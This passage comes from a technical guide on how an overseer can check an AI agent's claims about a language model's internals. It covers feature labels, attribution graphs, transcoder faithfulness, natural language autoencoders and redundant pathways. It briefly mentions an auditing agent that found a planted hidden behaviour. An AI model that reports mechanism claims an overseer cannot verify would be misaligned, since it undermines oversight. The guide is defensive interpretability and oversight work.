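The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09% for the feature to be active on half of the tokens the label picks out. A test on 100 inactive tokens can't establish a rate that low; 95% confidence would require about 3,300 randomly chosen inactive tokens with no false alarms. The purity score in *FADE* comes closer to measuring the share of picked-out tokens that activate the feature, because it penalises false alarms among the strongest activations. But Puri and colleagues deliberately include many strongly activating texts in the sample,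 so purity is likely to be lower in ordinary text.

### What an intervention adds

An intervention can show that a group of features matters even if the group's name is wrong. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports a large set of interventions that shows how much this kind of evidence can establish. Its method names groups of features in an attribution graph. A language model writes four or five short probe prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules then sort the features by the tokens on which they peak. A feature that consistently peaks on one content word gets that word as its name. A feature that peaks on words such as "is" or "the" just before a content word gets a name such as "say Austin", unless it is in the earliest layers.

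In the Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B, the rules put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. Birardi and Paulo tested such groups by suppressing those for one item and amplifying those for another, in swaps like the one from Texas to California. A swap counted as a hit if the first token of the new answer appeared in the model's continuation. They compared the labelled groups with random features, matched for number and layer, and with the graph's most influential features, matched for total influence.

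| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The groups clearly contain information that random features lack. But for each pair, the hit rates count the best result from seven combinations of groups, after a search for the best strength if the default failed. The random features had a similar search over three sets. Some of the combinations also amplify the groups for the answer itself, and getting the answer "Austin" by amplifying "say Austin" features is not evidence that another group represents Texas.

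Suppression is weaker evidence that a label is accurate than a swap is. In three of the four domains, the random interventions reduced the model's support for the original answer more than the labelled ones did. So if an agent reports that ablating its "Texas" features made "Austin" less likely, the overseer should ask what ablating the same number of unrelated features does.

Even a successful swap doesn't show which features a label belongs to. Human annotators had selected 21 features from a Dallas graph and put them into five groups. When Birardi and Paulo used these groups as the target of swaps from the other 49 states, 38 swaps succeeded. With the automatic groups as the target, 40 succeeded, although the two lists of features were very different.

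### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

*FADE* describes a feature that activates on the idiom "under someone's belt", as in "years of experience under her belt", but was labeled "belt". Clarity was low because texts that a language model wrote from this label did not activate the feature strongly. Responsiveness and purity were still high, presumably because few texts in the dataset mentioned any other kind of belt. An overseer who checked the label only against the dataset would have accepted it.

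The opposite error is a label that covers too little. Another feature's label captured its main concept, but the feature also responded strongly to unrelated concepts, which gave it low purity. A longer label might cover them all, but the agent's claim would then depend on a feature with several meanings, and the overseer would need to know which one applies on the prompt in question.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many labels are adequate. Three language models each labelled all 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Three interpretability researchers then gave final verdicts on 85 to 106 features each, in sessions of about two hours, and a classifier trained on their judgements sorted the rest. An estimated 45 to 51% of features were "well-explained". Another 43 to 46% had no coherent pattern in the texts that activated them, so no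 short label could have been right.

These percentages are rough because most of the verdicts came from the classifier. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' and the classifier's verdicts with a reference set of 233 features, which one author had labelled with help from a language model. On macro-F1, a score averaged over the categories, where 1 is a perfect match, the experts scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contains many ambiguous features, which probably made the classifier look worse than it is on typical ones.

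Automatic scores alone were worse than experts at recognising features without a pattern. When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with fixed score thresholds, 58% of these features passed as well explained, while the experts correctly identified 67 to 87% of them. The threshold was lenient, at an average score of 0.35 on measures where chance is 0.5, so a stricter one might have caught more. The experts made little use of the scores. They mainly compared the activating texts with a summary of what the three models' labels had in common, and an agent that reports only scores gives the overseer neither the texts nor the summary.

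### Labels that hold only at the peak

A label based only on a feature's strongest activations may describe only those. For example, a feature might be very active on "Texas" and moderately active on the name of any American state. The twenty texts that activate it most would all mention Texas, and so would its label. The label could then be wrong for a prompt where the feature is moderately active.

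This matters for attribution graphs because the prompt under study may activate a feature weakly. One feature that Birardi and Paulo examined had an activation of only 3.6 on the word "is" in the Dallas prompt, against about 63 in one probe. A label based on its strongest activations would have come from texts where it was about 17 times as active. The probes also covered weaker activations, however, and suggested the same role throughout.

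*DECODE* reduces the risk by dividing each feature's activations into four bands by strength and showing examples from every band. A label counts as adequate only if it fits all four. The totals combine this fault with others, so they don't show how common it is. An overseer can test for this fault directly by looking up how active the feature is on the agent's prompt and reading other texts with about the same activation.

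### Exceptions and shared labels

One of the experts in *DECODE* noticed a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". A second feature was active only on "state". Researchers call this feature absorption, where a feature appears to track a concept but, for no conceptual reason, another feature is active instead in some cases. Each label looked right on its own, and the expert found the exception only by comparing the two features.

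An undetected exception can mislead an agent about the mechanism. If the agent ablates the "sta" feature and sees no effect on a sentence containing "state", it may conclude that the model doesn't use the beginning of the word, when another feature carries that information. The experts' totals included only 18 to 57 features with such arbitrary splits. The true number is probably higher, since the experts and their classifiers recognised only 23 to 44% of the splits in the reference set.

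A label can also fit several features at once, a problem known as descriptive collision. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe tests that check whether an explanation also fits unrelated features. The *FADE* scores are consistent with a milder version of this problem. Clarity was lower for the larger autoencoder, and Puri and colleagues suggest that its features divide concepts so finely that the explainer struggles to describe the differences. Two features for different uses of "Texas" might then both get the label "Texas".

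Features that are grouped together have to share a name. The automatic method put 458 features under eight names, or about 57 features per name, while the human annotators averaged about four. A group name describes what the members have in common on a few probes, but it doesn't show that they have the same effect. An intervention on the whole group can succeed because of only a few of them.

### Triggers and effects

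A label written from activating texts describes what turns a feature on, but a mechanism claim also depends on what the feature does next. The two can differ. For example, the feature that was active on "is" in the Dallas prompt looked, from that prompt alone, like a detector for the verb. In the probes, it was active on various small words just before "capital", which suggests that it promotes "capital" as the next word.

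*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) examines a feature through its encoder weights, which determine which activations turn it on, and its decoder weights, which determine what it adds to the model's activations. Multiplying the decoder weights by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens shows which tokens the feature promotes directly, without the need for texts or an explainer.

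Liu and Deng then checked whether the ten tokens each feature promoted most belonged together, based on their spelling, their similarity inside the model and how strongly the feature favoured a few tokens over the rest. Averaged over layers, 24% of features passed all three tests in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. These shares depend on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from near zero in the first layers to over half in the last.

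Ablation in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B confirmed the effects. Removing a feature that had passed changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for comparable features that had failed. A feature can fail these tests and still have a definite function. Liu and Deng found features that mainly affect which positions the next layer's attention heads attend to, and removing one changed the relevant attention far more than removing a comparable feature did. A label that describes the texts a feature activates on or the tokens it promotes would miss this role.

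The low faithfulness scores in *FADE* also suggest that labels describe triggers better than effects. Labels written only from the tokens a feature promotes scored higher on faithfulness than the new labels based on activating texts (0.29 versus 0.21), but lower on clarity (0.38 versus 0.57). Some faithfulness scores may be low because the measure can't detect a feature whose role is to suppress a concept.

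Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to label a feature directly from its decoder weights. The best version agreed with Neuronpedia's labels on 56% of features in one test set. They note that agreement doesn't establish correctness, because Neuronpedia's labels come from texts that activate the feature. They also trained the model on such labels, so its labels and Neuronpedia's aren't independent evidence.

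The statistics that researchers use to select features for intervention provide related evidence. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) predicted how ablating a feature would change the model's answer. Predictions from the statistical association between activation and answer had the right direction in only 17 to 35% of cases. Predictions from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in the activation, were right in 91 to 97%. The first figures may be low partly because that method used only the last token, so it predicted no change for features active only on earlier tokens.

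Guo and colleagues also prove that two models can give identical outputs on every activation researchers observe and still respond differently to an intervention that pushes the activation in a new direction. Researchers can't distinguish such models with any statistic computed from those observations alone. The overseer of an agent usually has access to the model, so she can compute the gradient or run the intervention.

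### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes a whole activation in a few fragments of English instead of listing features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how it works and criticises it.

The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in the place where the embedding of a word would normally go, and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ. Researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

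FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is the average over the test set. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the descriptions are no more useful than always guessing the average. For three Claude models, the value was about 0.6 to 0.8. This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the verbalizer on text summaries written by Claude, then penalised it for moving too far from that style.

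Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction rewards a description for identifying an activation, whether or not it explains what the activation does. For example, a description might say "this state fires on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The detail about which words it fires on may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. An overseer cares about the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news, but that claim could be false without reducing the score. If the claim does affect the score, it does so by moving the estimate closer to the activation or further from it, regardless of whether the claim is true.

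This example is constructed, but Šekrst and Geld also cite a measurement by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who removed individual claims about the input text from the descriptions. Removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false but related claim hurt more than removing an unrelated one, though both trends were noisy. A false claim can therefore help reconstruction if it is close to the truth. The rate of invented details also did not fall during training. The removal test did not cover claims about the model's reasoning, so their effect on reconstruction remains unmeasured.

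The evidence for the method is what researchers found with it and then confirmed by other means. In one study, the descriptions indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the word to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another study, the descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data. An auditing agent using the tool also found the cause of a planted hidden behaviour without seeing the training data, which had not been done with earlier tools.

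Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and verifying them independently, so they and Šekrst and Geld largely agree about how to use the method. Šekrst and Geld's strongest point is about cases where no independent check exists. If a description attributes a hidden goal to a model, an experimenter may be able to show that the activation affects behaviour, but several other interpretations could predict the same effect. An overseer can treat such a description like a feature label, separating the words that locate the activation from the words that assign it a role, and asking the agent for evidence of the role.

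### Separating a right label from a nearly right one

A useful test must include cases where the proposed label and its closest rivals make different predictions. The overseer should look at activating texts before she reads the agent's label, because the label can influence what she sees. One expert in *DECODE* read the summary of the models' labels first, looked for literal mentions of "missing", and rejected a correct label. The feature responded to paraphrases such as "citation omitted".

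She can then test held-out positives, which are texts the explainer didn't see that should activate the feature if the label is accurate. For the label "Texas", these could mention Houston or the Lone Star State without using the word "Texas". If they don't activate the feature, the label is too broad or describes the wrong thing. She should also sample new texts that activate the feature at several strengths and check whether the label fits them. This reveals labels that are too narrow or fit only the strongest activations.

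Hard negatives are texts that resemble the positives but lack the concept. For "Texas", these could be sentences about Oklahoma, Louisiana and Arkansas. Suppose the main rival label is "southern state". A sentence about Houston doesn't distinguish the two labels, since both predict activation. Suppose also that the feature stays inactive on a sentence about a neighbouring state with probability 0.90 if "Texas" is right and 0.20 if "southern state" is. Each inactive result then multiplies the odds in favour of "Texas" by 4.5, and three multiply them by about 91 if the results are independent. They might not be independent because of absorption, in which other features may activate in place of this one on all three neighbours.

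Which negative examples to use depends on which differences are irrelevant to the label. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature for a grammatical pattern should respond to the same pattern in different words, while a feature for a particular word doesn't have to respond when that word is replaced.

The overseer can test a feature's label by predicting how changing the feature will affect the model's output. In the Dallas prompt, swapping the Texas features for California ones could change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" whether the features represent the states or merely promote their capitals. The overseer can separate these possibilities by changing the question to "The largest city in the state containing Dallas is". If the features represent the states, the same swap should change the answer from "Houston" to "Los Angeles". If the model answers "Sacramento" instead, the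 California features are promoting the capital, and their label is wrong.

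## Whether the graph shows the model's own computation

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so an agent can label every feature in it correctly and still be wrong about how the original model works. Šekrst and Geld say the graph explains the original only if the replacement is faithful to it. They compare this with research on model organisms, where biologists study one species and assume that the results carry over to another.

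The correction terms guarantee an exact match on the chosen prompt, so the match is not evidence of faithfulness. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that these terms are specific to one input, so the match holds only for that input. Even a transcoder that had learned nothing would match exactly after correction, because the correction terms would contain the whole MLP output.

### What the graph leaves unexplained

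An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier token and copies information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The graph shows what the head copied but takes the weights as given. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model should continue with "Sally". The model finds the name by attending to a word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph omits this step and shows only that the earlier "Sally" made "Sally" a more likely continuation.

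The omission matters more in their other example, a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to features that are active on the option marked B. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information affects the answer through the attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues had to search by hand to find three "correct answer" features that mattered. An overseer who saw only the graph could not tell whether the model had retrieved the date or selected B for some other reason.

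Error nodes are another gap. They stand for the part of each MLP output that the transcoder fails to reproduce, and they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the trace stops there. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders probably do worst on unusual text like this, which an overseer worried about misuse will often want explained.

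Two scores measure how much of a graph the error nodes take up. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or tokens, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the output's support that traces all the way back to the prompt. If every node gets 20% of its input from error nodes and each path from the prompt to the output has three steps, the completeness score is 0.80 but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. For one representative prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, which gives longer paths, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

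Pruning the graph removes more. In a graph for an acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while a looser setting left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. These scores describe the pruned graph, not the final diagram of a handful of boxes, on which the agent's one-sentence claim usually rests. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their diagrams because a diagram may omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

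The graph also contains only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. To find this circuit, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

### How closely replacement models match the original

The best-known fidelity figures come from the same March 2025 methods paper. Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement model without correction terms and checked whether its most likely next token matched the original model's. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement built with their largest transcoder matched on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%, which made the test harder than ordinary text would. The average normalised reconstruction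 error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matching the original on 98.7% of tokens. The prompts came from that study's own tasks, so this percentage isn't comparable with the earlier one. The study also concludes that the transcoder's quality can't explain why one kind of circuit was missing from this model. The 98.7% figure isn't enough to support that conclusion, because a replacement can produce the same output without using the original's steps.

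Perturbing both models and comparing their responses is a more direct test of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues first ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. A feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating it in the original model, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which.

They then disturbed the original model and the corrected replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The changes grew substantially further apart over the following layers, more in size than in direction. Larger transcoders reconstructed the activations better but did slightly worse on this test. An overseer should therefore not treat a low reconstruction error as a sign that the mechanism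 is right. A claimed chain across many layers also needs more checking than a link between neighbouring layers.

### A transcoder that memorises when the model does not

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how training can produce such a difference. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each output depends only on the input in the same position. A transcoder trained on random lists learns this solution. Olah then made one list, p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …], appear repeatedly in the training data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder acquired an extra feature, which contributes

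p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The term p·x is the sum of the first three inputs, and λ and b are learned numbers. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. On the list p, the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1, so it correctly writes [1, 1, 1] in the first three positions. The ordinary solution needs three active features to do this. Training penalises active features, so a single feature that responds to the whole list incurs a smaller penalty, and the three ordinary features shift so that they stay off when the input is p.

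If the second input drops from 1 to 0.9, the original network returns [1, 0.9, 1]. If the ordinary features are still off, the transcoder returns [0.9, 0.9, 0.9], because all three outputs depend on its one active feature, which has weakened. So the two networks give the same output for p but different outputs when p changes slightly. An agent that traced the graph for p would find a feature for this particular list and might report that the model had memorised it, when only the transcoder has.

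Olah found that the effect requires both repetition and a penalty on active features. Both are common in practice, and ordinary training text repeats licences, quotations and standard phrases many times. But the model may have memorised some of these too, in which case a feature for the phrase is correct.

A possible remedy is to compare the Jacobians of the original layer and the transcoder. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the example, the original's table has ones on the diagonal for the first three positions and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's has ones in all nine places. Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two tables, and the memorising feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly off. He calls the note preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims. He also warns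 that a transcoder could satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active.

### Skipped steps in cross-layer transcoders

Olah notes that a transcoder must match the model's activations after every layer, which limits how far its method can differ from the model's. The cross-layer transcoders behind Anthropic's graphs are less constrained because their features write to all later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that these transcoders can therefore represent a multi-step circuit as a sum of single-step ones.

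The researchers built a network with two MLP layers and set its weights by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if the two inputs in each pair differ. The network works in two steps, first computing e, f, g and h from the inputs and then computing i from them.

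A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced every output perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its first-layer features responded to combinations of inputs and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer, like a lookup table, so its graph shows the answer coming straight from the inputs. A transcoder with separate layers also reproduced every output, and its second-layer features read the intermediate values, as the real network does.

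The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because, once a feature is active, having it also write to later layers adds little to the penalty. The penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output weights, treated as a single vector. A feature that writes with equal strength to four layers has √4 = 2 times the length of one that writes to a single layer, while four separate single-layer features would have a total of 4 times that length.

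In real language models, the evidence is less direct because nobody knows the true circuit. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer version had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B that used a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the direct contribution to the output came from the first two layers, whereas in graphs that used per-layer transcoders, it was spread evenly across the layers.

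The two kinds of graph can also suggest different explanations. Given the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT licence, Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, features for lists of present-tense verbs combine with features that promote forms of "sell", which suggests that the model uses general grammar and a little memorisation. The cross-layer graph connects the output mainly to the individual words of the licence, which suggests pure memorisation.

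The verb features were also active outside the licence, on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Inhibiting them changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features, so it probably omits something the model uses. The researchers acknowledge, however, that the cross-layer graph might be right about this phrase and the per-layer graph wrong.

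Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a similar discrepancy. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph collapses this chain into its first layer, so it doesn't show the reinforcement.

One reader who objected online to the 2026 work asked for inputs on which the cross-layer transcoder gives the wrong answer, such as values other than 1 and −1. He said he cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers agreed that the test would be useful but replied that two circuits can give the same output on every input and still compute it differently. For example, one could multiply by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

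Another reader pointed out that a single layer can compute this Boolean function, and asked why it matters if the graph shows one step. The researchers answered that the network they built uses two steps, and that a transcoder is meant to show how the original network solved the task. The same reader thought the licence example showed only that the transcoder had missed a feature. The researchers accepted this description but argued that the penalty makes transcoders miss such features systematically, and said they were working on more cases.

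How much these objections matter depends on what the overseer needs the graph for. A skipped step may do no harm if she wants to predict outputs on familiar prompts. But it matters if she wants to know whether the model reasons through an intermediate step, or plans to remove a behaviour by disabling that step, because she is then relying on the graph to show that step correctly.

The proposed fix is to penalise a feature's output weights separately for each layer, so that the penalty for writing to four layers is four times the penalty for writing to one. The researchers had not tried it. A reader who experimented with it a little on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how the active features were distributed across layers.

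### Which transcoder features match the original

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) examines how well ordinary per-layer transcoders match the layers they imitate, using 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Some of the transcoders' features were near copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output weights. These "neuron features" made up over half of all feature activations in the late layers of many models, but a far smaller share in early layers.

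Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians by the cosine similarity between the two tables. In the absolute-value example above, this similarity would be 0.58 over the first three positions. For a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, it was about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored about the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05.

Two unrelated tables of this size would score close to 0, and Olah argues that even a good transcoder shouldn't match perfectly, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean that 70% of the graph is wrong. When a model spreads one concept over ten neurons, those neurons also respond to other things, and these extra responses appear in the model's Jacobian without being part of the mechanism. But the extra responses don't easily explain the gap between 0.3 and 0.05, which suggests that many features reproduce a layer's output without computing it the way the layer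 does.

The features also depended on the random seed. Two transcoders with about 256,000 features each, trained identically except for the seed, had about 20,400 features (8%) in common. These shared features accounted for about 20% of activations, and most were neuron features. An agent's rerun can't reveal this dependence on the seed because it uses the same transcoder each time. An overseer could compare the features in the agent's graph with those of a second transcoder, or use the weights alone to calculate how similar the graph's features are to the model's neurons.

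Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced each MLP with its most active neurons and a trained linear correction. This replacement predicted the original model's output distribution better than transcoders did, though it reconstructed the activations worse. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to improve reconstruction without affecting behaviour. But neurons were poor at representing specific two-word phrases, and one family of transcoders still gave graphs with higher replacement scores. In one case, transcoder features combined two to four neurons with several meanings into a clean feature for "red", so features that differ from individual neurons can be useful.

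The paper's evidence on cross-layer transcoders is preliminary. In two public transcoders of this kind, the features that wrote most to later layers were the least similar to any neuron. This fits the idea that the graph differs from the model at these long connections.

### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

Even a graph traced without a replacement model would be an incomplete explanation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attribution graphs from computational graphs, which give the function at each node and so let one calculate the output. An attribution graph records only the strength of each influence, so calculating the output still requires the original model.

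Suppose a node and its two sources, x and y, all equal 1. The node might compute the product xy or the sum x + y − 1. Both functions have the same gradient at this point, so a gradient-based attribution graph gives each source an edge of 1 in either case. If an experimenter multiplies both sources by ten, the product gives 100 and the sum gives 19, so the edges, though correct, don't determine what a strong intervention will do.

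Gradient-based estimates of an influence's size can also be wrong. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens whose scores would be equal, except that one feature raises the first token's score by 10. The first token then gets 99.995% of the attention. The gradient-based estimate is that removing the feature would lower this share by about 0.05 percentage points, but the share would actually fall to 50%. Anthropic's graphs omit this influence altogether because they treat attention patterns as fixed.

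Bushnaq and colleagues also question whether their own graphs show the model's computation. Their method splits the original model's weights into components that add up to those weights, so it needs no replacement model. They note that such a split could still be meaningless, because one could invent a separate component for each training example that produces the right output on that example, without looking inside the model. To rule this out, they require that removing any combination of components the method marks as unimportant for an input leave the output about the same, even when the combination is chosen to change the output as much as possible.

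Their decomposition of a small four-layer model only partly meets this requirement. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two output distributions are identical. A search of about 20 steps for harmful combinations raised the divergence to 0.83, and a search of 320 steps raised it to 40.2.

### Interventions that expose a wrong graph

Researchers usually address all these problems by intervening in the original model, because the result then doesn't come from the replacement model. But some interventions will succeed whether or not the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a direct edge between two features is "nearly forced to be confirmed" when the experimenter freezes attention. The edge measures how far the source feature's output weights align with the target feature's input weights. The intervention changes the activations along those same output weights,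 so the target's response follows from simple arithmetic. P(pass if false) in the odds formula for a passed check is then close to 1.

Suppose the graph shows A activating B and B activating C. Inhibiting A will lower B almost automatically, but C will fall only if the original model's layers carry the change forward. In the Dallas experiment, the drop in the "Texas" features was therefore weaker evidence than the change in the model's answer.

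Measuring a later effect isn't always enough, as the Boolean network shows. Suppose a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, so e, g and i are all 1. The cross-layer transcoder has a feature for this combination of inputs, and the feature writes to e, g and i. If an experimenter inhibits the feature at both layers, i drops. This seems to confirm the graph, but i drops because the intervention removed it directly. If she changes only what the feature writes to the first layer, the graph predicts that i will stay at 1, because it shows no route from e and g to i. The original network recomputes its second layer and gives 0, which shows that the graph skipped the step from e and g to i.

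Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. An overseer should instead choose the range beforehand and end it before the layer where she expects the effect.

| Intervention in the original model | Error it can expose | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit a feature and measure one that it feeds directly, with attention frozen | Almost none | Nearly all |
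| Inhibit a feature and measure effects several steps later | A chain that the original does not carry forward | A skipped step, if the intervention also overwrites the later layers |
| Repeat the intervention with attention free to change | Influence through the attention weights | A skipped step between MLP layers |
| Block what one layer passes to the next | A skipped step | Errors elsewhere in the graph |
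| Change each part of the input slightly | A feature that only the transcoder has memorised | Errors that appear only under large changes |

All the interventions that inhibit a transcoder feature depend on the transcoder. Šekrst and Geld observe that in the Dallas swap, the answer came from the original model, but the features that the researchers manipulated belonged to the transcoder. The overseer can avoid this dependence by patching activations from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas run, one layer and position at a time, and seeing where the answer changes to "Sacramento". This uses no transcoder, so a faulty one can't affect the result. It shows which layers and positions carry the information that distinguishes the two prompts, but not whether that information is the state, the city or the capital.

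## Whether other pathways produce the same behaviour

An attribution graph can be right about every link it shows and still omit another route to the same answer. When an agent writes that "the model finds the capital by first working out the state", a reader may take the sentence to assert any of three things about the pathway:

- Contribution: the model's support for the answer would be lower without the pathway.
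- Sufficiency: the pathway can produce the answer without help from any other route.
- Exclusivity: with the pathway disabled, nothing else in the model produces the answer.

An overseer who wants to know whether the model can reason through an intermediate step needs to show only that the pathway contributes to the behaviour. If she plans to remove a dangerous behaviour by disabling the pathway, she also needs to show that no other pathway can produce it.

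### An OR gate

Suppose components A and B both carry the information that the answer is "Austin", and a later component promotes "Austin" if at least one is active. An experimenter can test A by removal, running the Dallas prompt with A's activation from a prompt about another city, or by restoration, running that other prompt with A's activation from the Dallas prompt.

Restoring pathway A alone brings back "Austin", so A is sufficient. Removing A alone changes nothing because B is still active, but removing both eliminates the answer. An agent that reports only the restoration has good evidence that A is sufficient but none that A is the only pathway, because the test would have passed with or without B. An agent that reports only the removal of A might wrongly conclude that A doesn't matter.

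Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, compare this OR gate with two other ways in which components can combine:

| How A and B combine | Remove A | Restore A alone | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either is enough | No change | Answer returns | Answer lost |
| AND: both are necessary | Answer lost | No change | Answer lost |
| ADDER: their effects add up | Support falls partly | Support returns partly | Answer lost |

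Most circuit searches work by removing components, so they have trouble with OR gates, where either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce the behaviour. A search that deletes components one by one finds only one of the two, because once it has deleted A, deleting B would break the answer, so it keeps B. Searches that estimate effects from gradients can miss both, because a small change to A or B has no effect while the other is active.

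The preference for small circuits adds to the problem, because a circuit with one branch of an OR gate is as faithful as a circuit with both and has fewer parts. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness includes only one connection from each OR gate. A high faithfulness score is therefore no evidence that the agent has found every pathway.

To fix this, they search twice, once by removing connections and once by restoring them. Connections that appear only under restoration belong to OR gates, those that appear only under removal belong to AND gates, and those that appear in both are additive. The two searches have to be equally strict, or some additive connections will be put in the wrong group. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function.

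### The direct path from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues report a direct path alongside the two-step one, so they don't claim that the two-step route is exclusive. They found several parallel pathways for almost every prompt they investigated, and call this "the rule, not the exception".

The interventions did not test how much the direct path matters. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakens both the direct path and the path through Texas, and in the swap the injected California signal could override a direct path. After the swap in Gemma-2 2B, "Austin" kept a probability of 0.087, which could be explained by a direct path or by a Texas signal that the intervention had not fully suppressed.

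To measure the direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", an overseer could set the "Texas" features to a neutral value, such as their average over prompts about many states, without activating another state. She could then check how far "Austin" still leads other state capitals. If there is no other route from "Dallas", "Austin" should have no advantage over "Sacramento" or "Denver". She should not set the features to a negative multiple, because that would push against "Austin" and could hide the direct path.

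The direct path may also be an artefact of the cross-layer transcoder, since Lindsey and colleagues note that such transcoders make long-range connections more prominent. If "Austin" lost all its advantage once the "Texas" features were neutral, the direct connection in the graph would probably be a two-step path that the transcoder had shortened.

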